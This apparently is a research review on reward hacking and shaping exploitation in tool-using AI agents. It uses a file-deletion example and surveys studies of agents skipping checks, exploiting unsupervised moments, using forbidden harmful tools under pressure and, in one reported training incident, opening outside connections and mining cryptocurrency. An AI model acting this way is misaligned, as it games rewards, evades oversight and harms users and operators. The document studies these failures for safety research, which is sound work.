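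Knox and colleagues examined nine published reward functions for self-driving cars. Seven gave a higher score to a trip that ends in a crash halfway than to staying parked. The researchers then calculated how many crashes per kilometre it would take for each function to score driving below staying parked. For all nine, that rate was higher than a rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17.

A penalty can understate a tool's harm and still be large enough to keep that tool from scoring best. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of various sizes on nine flawed rewards. Four included the right concerns with the wrong weights. Only one of those four led to worse true performance in the overall results, though true performance also fell in another when training went on for longer. The other five rewards measured something different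 from what mattered, left a concern out, or covered only part of the area, and four of them led to worse true performance. Nine cases are few, but the pattern fits a threshold effect, in which a penalty that is too small still deters the agent until it falls below the point where the harmful tool scores best.

Missed harm has the same effect as a smaller penalty. If the grader notices only half the harms, the average penalty for the bulk deletion drops from $0.08D$ to $0.04D$, and the threshold doubles from 1.875 to 3.75. A detection rate of about half is realistic. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026) had a language model judge whether an agent had caused harm from the record of its actions. In two test environments, this judge caught 53% of confirmed harms. Adding a second judge, which inspected the files and databases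 afterwards, raised this to 94%. At those rates, the threshold would be about 3.5 with the first judge alone and 2.0 with both.

Setia and colleagues used tasks designed to make agents do harm, so the rates may differ for an ordinary clean-up. Two of their findings are still relevant to the shared drive. In about half of the cases the first judge missed, its reasons included that the agent had followed instructions, and a user who asks an agent to remove old files has more or less asked for a bulk deletion. In another case, the judge that inspected the files could not tell an erased file from one that had never existed, but a judge with both kinds of evidence caught the deletion.

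However, giving a judge more evidence does not always help. *Claw-Eval* (2026) gave a judge every tool call and the source code of the full grading system, and the judge missed 12 of 27 safety violations. It missed the same 12 when it also had the server's logs. Fixed rules that tested the parameters of each call caught all 12.

False alarms also penalize the careful path. Suppose the grader flags a fraction $r$ of harmful episodes and a fraction $f$ of harmless ones, whichever path the agent took. B's extra penalty is then $0.08(r - f)D$, and the threshold for $D$ becomes $1.875/(r - f)$. In *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026), a judge that read only the request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of faulty episodes, depending on the type of fault. These faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge flagged the fault-free versions just as often. For such a judge, $r - f$ is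 zero, and no value of $D$ would make the careful path score higher.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found the same for agents that place medical orders. Judges that read only the answer flagged 56% of correct episodes and could not pick out errors that left the answer unchanged. When the judges read the full record, $r - f$ rose to 0.75, which would put the drive's threshold at 2.5. Ghafouri also deleted a required laboratory check from 38 correct episodes but kept the order that followed it, and the benchmark's own grader accepted all 38. If a designer used that grader as a reward and added a penalty per call, an agent would get more reward by skipping the check than by running it.

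All these thresholds assume that the agent can't tell which harms the grader will notice. In another world from Leike and colleagues, it can. The agent loses 30 points if it takes a shortcut across a certain tile while a supervisor is present. The supervisor is there in half of the episodes, and the agent can see when. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the unsupervised shortcut earns 47 points, though its true value is 17. The detour earns roughly 40. If the agent couldn't see the supervisor, the shortcut would average 32 points and the detour would score higher. Since it can, the highest-scoring policy is to take the detour under supervision and the shortcut otherwise, and raising the penalty from 30 to 3,000 points would not change that.

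### Costs that come later or fall on others

The agent receives a penalty for each call immediately, in every episode, but the harm from deleting a contract may not appear until a colleague looks for it three months later. By then the agent has already received its score, so the reward includes no penalty for the loss, even if the designer set $D$ at 5 and the grader would recognise the harm as soon as it appeared.

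Discounting has a milder version of this effect within a long episode. If the penalty for harm comes $H$ steps after the deletion, it counts as only $\gamma^H D$ at the time of the choice, and the threshold rises to about $1.875/\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a delay of 100 steps, the threshold is 5.1, slightly more than the user's real loss. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) prove a similar bound in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* for cases where harm becomes unavoidable some steps before it happens, and the penalty in their bound also grows in proportion to $1/\gamma^H$. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) gives a continuous-time example in which the smallest sufficient penalty grows exponentially with the time to failure. For language models, which developers nearly always train without discounting, the end of the episode is probably the larger problem.

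Harm to third parties can be missing from the reward even when everyone reports honestly. Suppose that, of the total loss of 5, the person who asked for the clean-up bears 1 and colleagues bear 4. If the designer sets $D$ from the requester's ratings, $D$ is 1 and the bulk deletion gets the higher reward. Pan and colleagues observed a similar shift of harm in simulated traffic, where the reward was the average speed of the cars. Larger models learned to stop a car on the slip road and never let it merge. This stranded its passengers but raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down.

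*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) argues that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do other tasks in the same environment. *Be Considerate* (2021) extends the concern to what other agents will still be able to do. Both ideas explain why the clean-up's reward understates the value of the contract. That value lies in later work, much of it done by other people, and the episode includes none of it.

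### Finding the term to blame

Removing the shaping term and ranking the paths again shows whether shaping caused a bad ranking. In the example, the penalty for harm depends on an outcome, so it belongs to the base reward, while the penalty per call is the shaping term. Without the per-call penalty, A scores 1 and B scores $1 - 0.08D$.

| Case | Base reward, A | Base reward, B | Shaped reward, A | Shaped reward, B | Effect of the call charge |
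|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D = 1$ | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 | Reverses the ranking |
| $D = 0$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 | Breaks a tie |
| $D = 1$, and A succeeds only 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.87 | Widens a lead that B already had |
| $D = 2$ | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.79 | Narrows A's lead |

The reversal in the first row occurs for every $D$ between 0 and 1.875. The third row could arise if the checks sometimes use up the agent's step limit, and removing the call charge would not help in that case.

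Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each, which makes this test possible. They judged that 13 of the 19 driving studies they reviewed had used shaping. They looked closely at eight of the 13, and none described which part of the reward was shaping.

Removing the call charge entirely goes slightly too far, since calls do use some resources. A more precise test sets the charge to its real value of 0.01. Then A scores 0.96 and B, the bulk deletion, scores $0.99 - 0.08D$, so B wins only if $D$ is below 0.375. If $D$ is between 0.375 and 1.875, B wins in the original setup because the designer set the call charge too high. If $D$ is below 0.375, B wins even with the call charge at its real value, so the charge for harm needs correcting.

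The test can also miss other incentives for short episodes. Leike and colleagues scored their gridworlds without discounting future rewards, but used a discount when training their agents. If the penalty of 1 point per step were removed from the box world, the two routes would have the same undiscounted score, but training would still favour the shorter one because of the discount.

The ranking also does not explain everything an agent does. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, put four language models into a text version of the supervisor world. The models had not been trained on it, and the prompt described the grid and the possible moves but not the rewards. All four preferred the shorter path across the tile, whether or not a supervisor was present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 points on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one, a gap close to the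 15 points that crossing the tile in every unsupervised episode would produce. An agent that takes a shortcut after training may therefore have preferred it before training. Showing what the shaping term added requires a comparison with the untrained model or with one trained without the term.

### Is this only a bad base reward?

One could object that the real mistake was setting $D$ too low, rather than setting the call charge too high. If $D$ is 5, the user's actual loss, A scores higher, 0.80 to 0.55, even though the call charge is still five times too high.

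That is true, but it shows only that correcting the penalty for harm is one possible repair. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts a reward as misspecified when it doesn't preserve the true objective's order of preference. By that standard, the base reward with $D = 1$ passes for these two paths because it ranks A above B, as the user does, while the shaped reward fails because it reverses that order. The objection is right about the margin, however. The base reward separates the paths by only 0.08, compared with 0.37 under the user's own values, so a modest penalty per call was enough to reverse the order. The objection is stronger with $D = 0$, because the paths tie and any small incentive for speed could have broken the tie.

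### When the shortcut is the right choice

A second objection is that people skip checks all the time, and often sensibly. By the user's own prices, the three checks cost 0.03, so they are worth making only if they prevent an average loss of more than that. At a probability of 0.08, the bulk deletion is the better choice whenever the possible loss is below 0.375, as it might be for temporary files that a program can recreate. For a loss of 5, it is better only when the probability is below 0.6%. (A user who especially fears rare disasters would want checks at lower probabilities than this.)

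*Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds this distinction into its reward. The agent should call a harmless tool directly when the request is also harmless, and ask for confirmation when an ambiguous request involves a sensitive tool. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) similarly argues that the penalty should be large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking into a vase instead of around it, but not the large gain from breaking eggs when the task is to make an omelette.

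The agent's choice of B shows a fault in the reward only when the user would not have chosen B. If the designer sets $D$ to the user's true loss but leaves the call charge at 0.05, the reward wrongly favours B for losses between 0.375 and 1.875. For smaller losses B is the right choice, and for larger ones the reward favours the careful path despite the exaggerated charge.

The careful path may also use more calls than it needs. If a single lookup returned the owners, dates and backups together, checking and deleting would take two calls and score 0.90. The bulk deletion would then score higher only when $D$ was below 0.625.

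## Reward hacking in tool use: definitions and causes

The bulk deletion earns a high reward but serves the user badly. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means gaining proxy reward through behaviour that lowers or fails to serve the intended value. A *proxy reward* is any measurable reward that stands in for the intended value, so the base reward and the shaped reward for the shared drive are both proxies. *Shaping exploitation* is reward hacking in which the bad behaviour earns more reward than the alternative only because of a shaping term. With $D = 1$, the bulk deletion meets this narrower definition, because it outscores the careful path only when the reward also penalises calls.

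### A robot that pours away bleach

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives an early example of a reward for using up supplies. A designer notices that an office cleaning robot's success is proportional to how fast it uses supplies such as bleach, so the designer bases the robot's reward on that rate. The robot may then use more bleach than it needs, or pour it down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, an observation from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

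A bonus for each tool call can go wrong in the same way. In the episodes a designer has examined, agents that search more may well answer more questions correctly. If the designer then rewards each search, the agent can earn the bonus even with searches that find nothing useful.

If a cleaning robot's entire reward is for using bleach, the base reward is at fault. If the designer instead rewarded a clean office and added a small bonus for each litre of bleach used, the bonus would be a shaping term. The robot would then waste bleach only if the bonus exceeded the reward it lost elsewhere by doing so.

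### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under one reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under another. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

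In other words, the two rewards put some pair of policies in opposite orders. A tie under one of the rewards does not count. The shared drive gives an example, with $D = 1$ and the user's own prices for the intended value:

| Policy | Intended value | Base reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful path | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Bulk deletion | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Careful path that runs out of steps in 10% of episodes | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

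If only the policies in the first two rows are available, the base reward is unhackable with respect to the intended value, and the shaped reward is hackable. Adding the third policy makes the base reward hackable too, because it ranks the less reliable careful path just below the bulk deletion, while the user strongly prefers the careful path.

Adding policies can only make hackability more likely. Skalse and colleagues show that over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. This is because random choice lets an agent mix behaviours in any proportion. If two rewards trade one behaviour off against another at even slightly different rates, some mixture falls between those rates, and the two rewards rank it differently.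 Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. For a finite list of policies, however, a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

Almost any practical reward is therefore hackable, so calling a reward hackable gives a designer limited information. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition also counts policies that score very well on the true reward but poorly on the proxy, and training on the proxy is unlikely to find those. For example, they note that an agent learning to wash dishes probably won't solve climate change.

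Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, find the definition too restrictive and start instead from how people choose proxies. A designer has some ordinary range of behaviour in mind, and picks a measure that goes up and down with the true reward within that range. Call this ordinary behaviour the reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a language model it could be the model before reinforcement learning. A proxy $\tilde{R}$ qualifies as reasonable if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is positive over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for such a proxy ends up worse than the starting point:

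$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R)$$

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and describes it as less strict than the earlier one.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested it in simulators that Pan and colleagues had used, including the one with the blocked slip road. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as cars behave roughly as human drivers do. Training on average speed lowered the true reward from −2.28 to −57.38 thousand. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the proxy prioritized reducing the cost of insulin, and training on it lowered the true reward from −72.6 to −599 thousand. This is the reverse of the bleach example, because the proxy penalizes the use of something the patient needs.

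Even if a designer measures a high correlation between the shaped reward and the intended value before training, training on the shaped reward can still lower that value. Suppose that each episode is a single action, and that before training the agent chooses the careful path in 70% of episodes and the bulk deletion in the other 30%. With $D = 1$, the correlation is about 0.91, mostly because both quantities fall sharply in the few episodes that destroy needed files. The average value to the user is 0.85, but it falls to 0.59 if training makes the agent choose the bulk deletion every time.

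Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, whether reward hacking has occurred also depends on how the agent behaved before training. If the agent had always chosen the bulk deletion, its value to the user would have been 0.59 both before and after training, and no reward hacking would have occurred.

### The argument in four premises

The definitions establish that a proxy can go wrong. The case for expecting harm from a trained agent needs more, and it can be put as four premises:

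1. The proxy reward leaves out a cost, or counts it too lightly.
2. Some way of using an available tool incurs that cost and scores higher than the safe alternative.
3. Training tries that way of using the tool.
4. Training reinforces it.

If all four are true, the agent will use the tool harmfully more often than it did before training.

Every reward leaves something out, but many omissions are harmless. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse cleaning plan above a better one. If it counts only the attic, then cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning both other rooms scores 0, although the owner values the second plan twice as much. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything left out matters no more in total than any single thing the reward counts.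 A reward that counts the finished task but omits lost files fails this test, because the user counts the task as a gain of 1 and the lost files as a loss of 5.

**The available tool.** A designer may be able to remove the access or tool that an exploit needs. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested this with agents on multi-step tool tasks. The changes, which included restricting which files the agents could read, protecting the scoring files and verifying each step, cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success fell only from 83.2% to 82.8%. This approach works well when an exploit depends on something the task doesn't require, such as access to the grader's files. It works less well for the shared drive, because an agent that has to delete files needs a tool for deleting them, and a call that was harmless once can be destructive later.

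The best evidence against the third premise, that the model will try the exploit during training, comes from Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026). *Which Loopholes Get Found?* trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems, with another language model's verdict as the only reward. It studied 14 kinds of worthless answer that such judges sometimes accept. Without fine-tuning to encourage them, the model gave such answers only 19 times in 174,760. In three control runs of 300 training steps, it never learned to exploit the judge. The researchers saw exploitation only after they had fine-tuned the model to give these answers more often.

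They could then predict which flaw the model would exploit first. For each kind of answer they computed its *exposure*, the expected number of times per training step that the model would produce it and the judge would accept it:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

$N$ is the number of answers per step (256 here), $\hat{p}$ is the rate at which the starting model gives that kind of answer, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first flaw to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. Every flaw that took hold in these runs started with an exposure of at least 1.92.

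So rare exploits may well stay undiscovered, but skipping a check is not rare. The example policy at the start of the report deleted a file without a lookup 20% of the time. If 92% of those deletions do no damage, then 256 attempts per step would include about 47 rewarded shortcuts. That is far above 1.92, though the comparison is rough because Lyu and colleagues' figures come from one small model without tools. In the supervisor gridworld, the models Çağatan and Zhao tested took the shorter path before any training on it.

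**Under GRPO, training reinforces an exploit only if its reward beats its group's average.** In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, this made exploitation depend on difficulty. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, so an accepted exploit got an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, the judges accepted almost two thirds, the advantage was only 0.7 to 0.8, and no run led to exploitation. Training may therefore do little to reinforce the shortcut in an agent that already clears the drive reliably.

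That conclusion holds when the reward depends only on passing or failing, but a shaping term can change it. Suppose eight attempts all clear the drive, seven by the careful path and one by a bulk deletion that happens to do no damage. With a pass-or-fail reward, all eight advantages are zero. With the penalty of 0.05 per call, the deletion gets an advantage of +2.65 and each careful attempt gets −0.38.

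Further training may not undo the habit either. Çağatan and Zhao trained four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on their text gridworlds. The visible reward rose, but the hidden one did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which let the models settle on a strategy that raised the visible reward before they had tried a safer one. Assigning credit more finely and prompting the models to explore did not solve the problem.

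### How often finished agents exploit a task

Thaman measured how often 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, all since superseded, take such opportunities. Each agent worked in a sandbox with a command line, Python and file access. The tasks involved building a data pipeline, investigating service logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing records from scattered files. Each of these four areas had six steps, and a hidden grader recomputed the results. Separate rule-based checks searched each run's log for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative. A manual audit of 50 flagged runs found that 94% had been flagged correctly.

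The most common exploit, at 31%, was skipping or faking a required step, such as a mandatory verification. Another 24% used information that was available near the task but not part of it. Among exploitative runs where the model's reasoning was visible, 72% included an explicit justification, which in the published examples was usually efficiency.

A harder version of each task lengthened the honest work and left the available exploits unchanged. The median honest solution went from 12 tool calls to 23, and the exploit rate rose in every model. Seven of them show the range:

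| Model | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

For the models that started near zero, the individual increases could be chance, but all 13 models showed an increase. We would expect this pattern if agents weigh the length of the honest route against the shortcut. The benchmark had no penalty per call, so any preference for shorter routes must have come from the models' earlier training or from the 15-minute limit on each task.

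Exploits also became much more common when Thaman's chains of linked steps reached a length of five. The fifth step is the first whose result the agent cannot check, because the grader uses data that the agent never sees.

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from comparing two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, exploited 0.6% of the time (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time (10.0% to 18.5%). The gap was similar in all four areas, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

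But the models differ in all their training after pretraining. R1-Zero had reinforcement learning and lacked the worked examples that V3 learned from, and either difference could account for some of the gap, so Thaman describes the comparison as observational. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero both for correct answers and for using the required format. The format reward would count as shaping here, but comparing R1-Zero with V3 can't isolate its effect because the models differ in both rewards.

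*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models in something closer to a before-and-after test. In each pair, the developer had trained the second model from the first, using reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model exploited its instructions more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in coding tasks and by 43% in the others. Some of the increase reflects greater capability, since the earlier models sometimes got stuck before they reached the point where an exploit was possible. The smallest increase was in the pair whose first model had already learned from other models' reasoning. Together with Thaman's results, this is fairly good evidence that reinforcement learning for reasoning increases exploitation. Neither study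 varied a bonus or a penalty, so they don't show how much reward shaping contributed.

### Telling shaping exploitation from similar failures

An agent can delete the wrong file for several reasons, and they call for different repairs.

| Failure | Example on the shared drive | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping exploitation | The agent skips the lookups because every call costs 0.05 | Change or remove the charge |
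| Reward tampering | The agent edits the record from which the software computes its score | Protect the scoring software |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Every drive in training had a backup, so the agent learned to delete freely, and the real drive has none | Train on drives without backups |
| Poisoned tool | An attacker rewrites a tool's description so that the agent calls it and destroys files | Secure the tool and its description |
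| Honest error | The agent misreads a date and deletes a file that is still in use | Improve the agent or the information it gets |

How the shaped reward would score a harmful act helps distinguish shaping exploitation from other causes. Shaping exploitation scores well because the reward favours it. In goal misgeneralisation, the agent learned a habit that was right throughout training but is wrong in a new setting, where a sound reward would score it badly. An honest error usually scores badly too.

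Tampering also produces a high score, and Skalse and colleagues treat it as a special case of reward hacking. They add that the boundary is imprecise, because a reward could in principle penalise tampering if the agent's state recorded the effects of the tampering. The distinction still matters for tool use, because changing the penalty for each tool call does not stop an agent that can write its own score.

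When a tool is poisoned, an attacker's text, not the reward, causes the unsafe choice, although a penalty per call could make the attack more likely to succeed by discouraging the agent from running a check. An agent can behave similarly without an attacker if it has learned to associate cues in a prompt with particular tools.

Honest error is the hardest to recognise from behaviour alone. Çağatan and Zhao describe a gridworld with a tile on which the agent may be shut down, and a safe agent does not try to avoid it. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well on safety because it mistook the tile for an object to collect and walked onto it. In another of their gridworlds, the agent should complete laps of a track. Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored −9.06 on the hidden reward when the prompt did not mention this task, and 21.96 out of a maximum of roughly 45 when the prompt told it to complete laps. So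 a good part of what looked like reward hacking was a failure to understand the task. Stating the task plainly and repeating the test is a simple way to tell the two apart.

### Two hard cases

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,874 tasks in which an agent chooses between a safe tool and a harmful one. The tasks simulate work in cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the self-replication of AI systems. The instructions state that both tools achieve the goal, but they forbid the harmful one and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool then fails every time with an error that is not the agent's fault. Meanwhile, up to 12 messages put growing pressure on the agent, for example through an approaching deadline or financial losses.

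On average, the models used the harmful tool in 46.9% of tasks under pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate among the leading models, at 79.0%. Without pressure, most models rarely used the harmful tool, though Qwen3 8B did in about 58% of tasks. The models almost always described the harmful tools as unsafe when asked, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain the results. The tools' names had a large effect. When the researchers gave the harmful tools innocuous names but kept the warnings, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%.

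The experiment does not show that a shaping term caused the harmful choices, because Sehwag and colleagues tested finished models and had no training reward to examine. In the shared-drive example, both paths finish the task and the shortcut only saves calls. In *PropensityBench*, however, the safe tool never works, so the agent must either do harm or fail. The harmful tool's advantage in the reversal condition is therefore task success, and a base reward given only for finishing would favour it even without shaping.

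The second case happened during training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba built ROME, a model for software tasks carried out with tools. The company's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in, but then compared the firewall's timestamps with the training logs and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In one instance the agent had opened a remote-access connection to an outside machine. It had also used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Its prompts did not include instructions to do either, and its tasks did not require them.

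*Let It Flow* calls the mining an instrumental side effect of tool use under reinforcement learning. The paper's description of the reward does not show reward hacking. The reward gives positive feedback only when an episode passes all its unit tests, so mining itself receives no reward. The description also includes no bonus for tool calls or for acquiring resources, so it does not show shaping exploitation either.

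Training may have accidentally strengthened unrelated actions in episodes that passed their tests, as with the needless file listing in the first GRPO example. Or the model may have picked up the behaviour before reinforcement learning began. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know how often the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning, and whether episodes with mining passed their tests more often than the rest. The account of the incidents includes neither figure.

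## Paying or charging for each tool call

Isolating the effect of a shaping term requires changing that term and keeping everything else the same, as Srinivasan did in *Learning When to Use Tools*, a student project for a Stanford course. The agent is a network of about 6,000 parameters, not a language model, but the environment is small enough to make the agent's behavior easy to explain.

### One environment, three rewards

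The environment, MultiToolEnv, gives the agent one question per episode. The question needs arithmetic, a fact from a small database, or both, and is easy, medium or hard. At each step the agent can think, run a calculator, query the database or answer. Thinking only uses up a step, and an episode that reaches ten steps without an answer counts as wrong.

Srinivasan hides the type of question, so the agent has to infer which tool it needs from the other information it receives. It can also answer without a tool, and is then right with probability 0.9 on an easy question, 0.5 on a medium one and 0.1 on a hard one. The right tool raises this probability to about 1, a gain of about 0.1 on an easy question and 0.9 on a hard one.

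The three rewards differ only in how they treat calls:

$$R_{\text{outcome}} = C - 0.01\,T$$

$$R_{\text{charge}} = C - 0.01\,T - \lambda n$$

$$R_{\text{bonus}} = C - 0.01\,T + 0.1\,u - 0.05\,w$$

$C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $T$ is the number of steps, and $n$ is the number of tool calls. The charge $\lambda$ is 0.05 unless stated otherwise. In the last formula, $u$ is the number of calls to a tool that matches the question, and $w$ is the number of calls to one that doesn't.

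Srinivasan then scored all the agents on one common measure, accuracy minus 0.1 per call, called the cost-adjusted reward. The table gives averages over three training runs, with two fixed rules for comparison:

| Agent | Accuracy | Calls per episode | Cost-adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on outcome only | 0.997 | 1.32 | 0.865 |
| Trained with a charge per call | 0.985 | 1.00 | 0.885 |
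| Trained with a bonus for useful calls | 0.980 | 8.1 | 0.17 |
| Never uses a tool | 0.535 | 0 | 0.535 |
| Always uses exactly the right tools | 1.000 | 1.30 | 0.870 |

The agent rewarded only for outcomes used tools on nearly every question, including the easy ones. The penalty for each call reduced the number of calls by about a quarter and lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. The bonus for each call raised the number of calls about sixfold.

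### Why farming the bonus pays

Each matching call earns a reward of 0.1 minus a step penalty of 0.01, a net gain of 0.09, and the agent can earn it again by repeating the same calculation. One call followed by a correct answer scores $0.09 + 0.99 = 1.08$. Nine calls followed by the answer score $0.81 + 0.99 = 1.80$. Training used a discount of 0.99, so each extra call also delays the reward for the answer and lowers its value by about 0.01, far too little to cancel the 0.09 gain. The trained agent averaged 8.1 calls in 9.1 steps, close to the ten-step limit. The invariance theorem does not apply because the agent keeps the bonuses when the episode ends.

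The behaviour is obvious from the number of calls per episode, but not from accuracy. The agent collects its bonuses first and then the reward for answering, so it still answers 98% of questions correctly, less than two percentage points from the outcome-only agent. Srinivasan's measure of unnecessary calls was also zero for this agent, so the measure evidently doesn't count repeated calls to the right tool.

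In other environments, an agent can pursue the bonuses instead of the task. Another student project from the same course trained a network of about 7,000 parameters to direct a fixed 7-billion-parameter code model in repairing faulty Python programs. The network's actions included editing the program, writing a test, running the tests and stopping. It earned 1 point only if it stopped with the tests passing. The students then added eight small reward terms to encourage careful testing. In all five training runs with these terms, the pass rate on 29 held-out problems ended at zero. When a penalty for resource use replaced the terms, the pass rate was about 78%.

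The shaped agents ran tests on 31% of steps and chose to stop on 4%, compared with 8% and 19% for the agents penalized for using resources. Most of the shaped agents' episodes hit the 20-step limit and so ended without the point for a repaired program. Four of the five runs had passed at least 80% of a smaller test set early in training, before the agents found that the bonuses gave more reward. One term gave 0.10 for a new test that exposed an existing bug. An agent can keep collecting that bonus only while the program stays broken, which may have contributed to the collapse. The runs collapsed even though the students had already closed one loophole by rewarding only the first test run after each edit.

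Both projects used tiny networks, but Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes similar trouble with language models. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model to fix real bugs in software repositories. When the model was rewarded only for passing the tests, it almost never succeeded, and within about thirty training steps its outputs had shrunk to around four tokens. Verma then changed the training method and added points for things such as how many commands the model ran and whether it produced a code change. Training became stable, but only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Verma concludes that the extra points rewarded activity rather than fixing bugs.

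The shaping was only partly responsible for this result. Verma also thinks the bugs were too hard for a model of this size, and there were only about 280 of them to learn from. The extra points gave the model something to learn from when every attempt failed, but they reinforced the wrong behavior.

A search agent that Verma trained is a clearer example, because it had been improving before its accuracy fell. Its reward included a bonus for answers supported by the retrieved text and penalties for tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. These terms applied whether or not the answer was right. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, while accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from roughly 27% to 20%. Verma then multiplied the extra terms by a factor that is zero for a wrong answer and grows as the answer improves, so the agent could no longer make up for wrong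 answers with good search habits.

Giving the bonus only for correct answers would do little in MultiToolEnv. The farming agent there answers correctly 98% of the time, so it would keep almost every bonus. The restriction stops an agent from sacrificing correctness to collect bonuses, but an agent that answers correctly can still collect them by making pointless calls.

### How large should the charge be?

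Srinivasan also trained agents with seven different charges:

| Charge per call | Accuracy | Calls, all questions | Calls, easy | Calls, medium | Calls, hard | Cost-adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.998 | 1.29 | 1.27 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.870 |
| 0.05 | 0.982 | 1.02 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 0.880 |
| 0.10 | 0.975 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.29 | 1.29 | 0.894 |
| 0.20 | 0.973 | 0.81 | 0 | 1.28 | 1.29 | 0.892 |
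| 0.30 | 0.925 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.16 | 0.866 |
| 0.50 | 0.727 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.704 |
| 1.00 | 0.535 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.535 |

As the charge rises, the agent stops using tools on easy questions, then on medium ones, and finally on hard ones. Simple arithmetic predicts most of the table. Using a tool increases the reward if the gain in accuracy exceeds the charge plus 0.01 for the step, and this deduction doubles for questions that need both tools. At a charge of 0.50, the deduction for a hard question that needs one tool is 0.51 and the gain is 0.9, so the agent should make the call. For a hard question that needs both, the deduction is 1.02, so the agent should guess. If a third of the questions need both tools, the agent should average 0.67 calls per hard question, and Srinivasan measured 0.68.

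An agent *overuses* a tool when it makes calls that are worth less than they cost, and *underuses* it when it skips calls that are worth more. Selective use means making a call only when the benefit justifies the cost. If each call costs 0.1, the agent trained without a charge overuses tools on easy questions. The agent trained with a charge of 1.00 underuses them everywhere, and its accuracy falls to 0.535, the same as that of an agent that never had tools.

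Whether a particular call counts as overuse depends on what calls really cost, and the best charge here depends largely on the cost assumed in the evaluation. The cost-adjusted reward deducts 0.1 per call, so an agent trained with a charge of 0.10 was trained on nearly the same score that Srinivasan used to judge it. If calls really cost 0.02, the uncharged agent would come first, with about 0.97. If they cost 0.30, the agent trained at 0.30 would come first, with about 0.75. The sweep therefore supports setting the charge near the real cost, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.10 in other settings.

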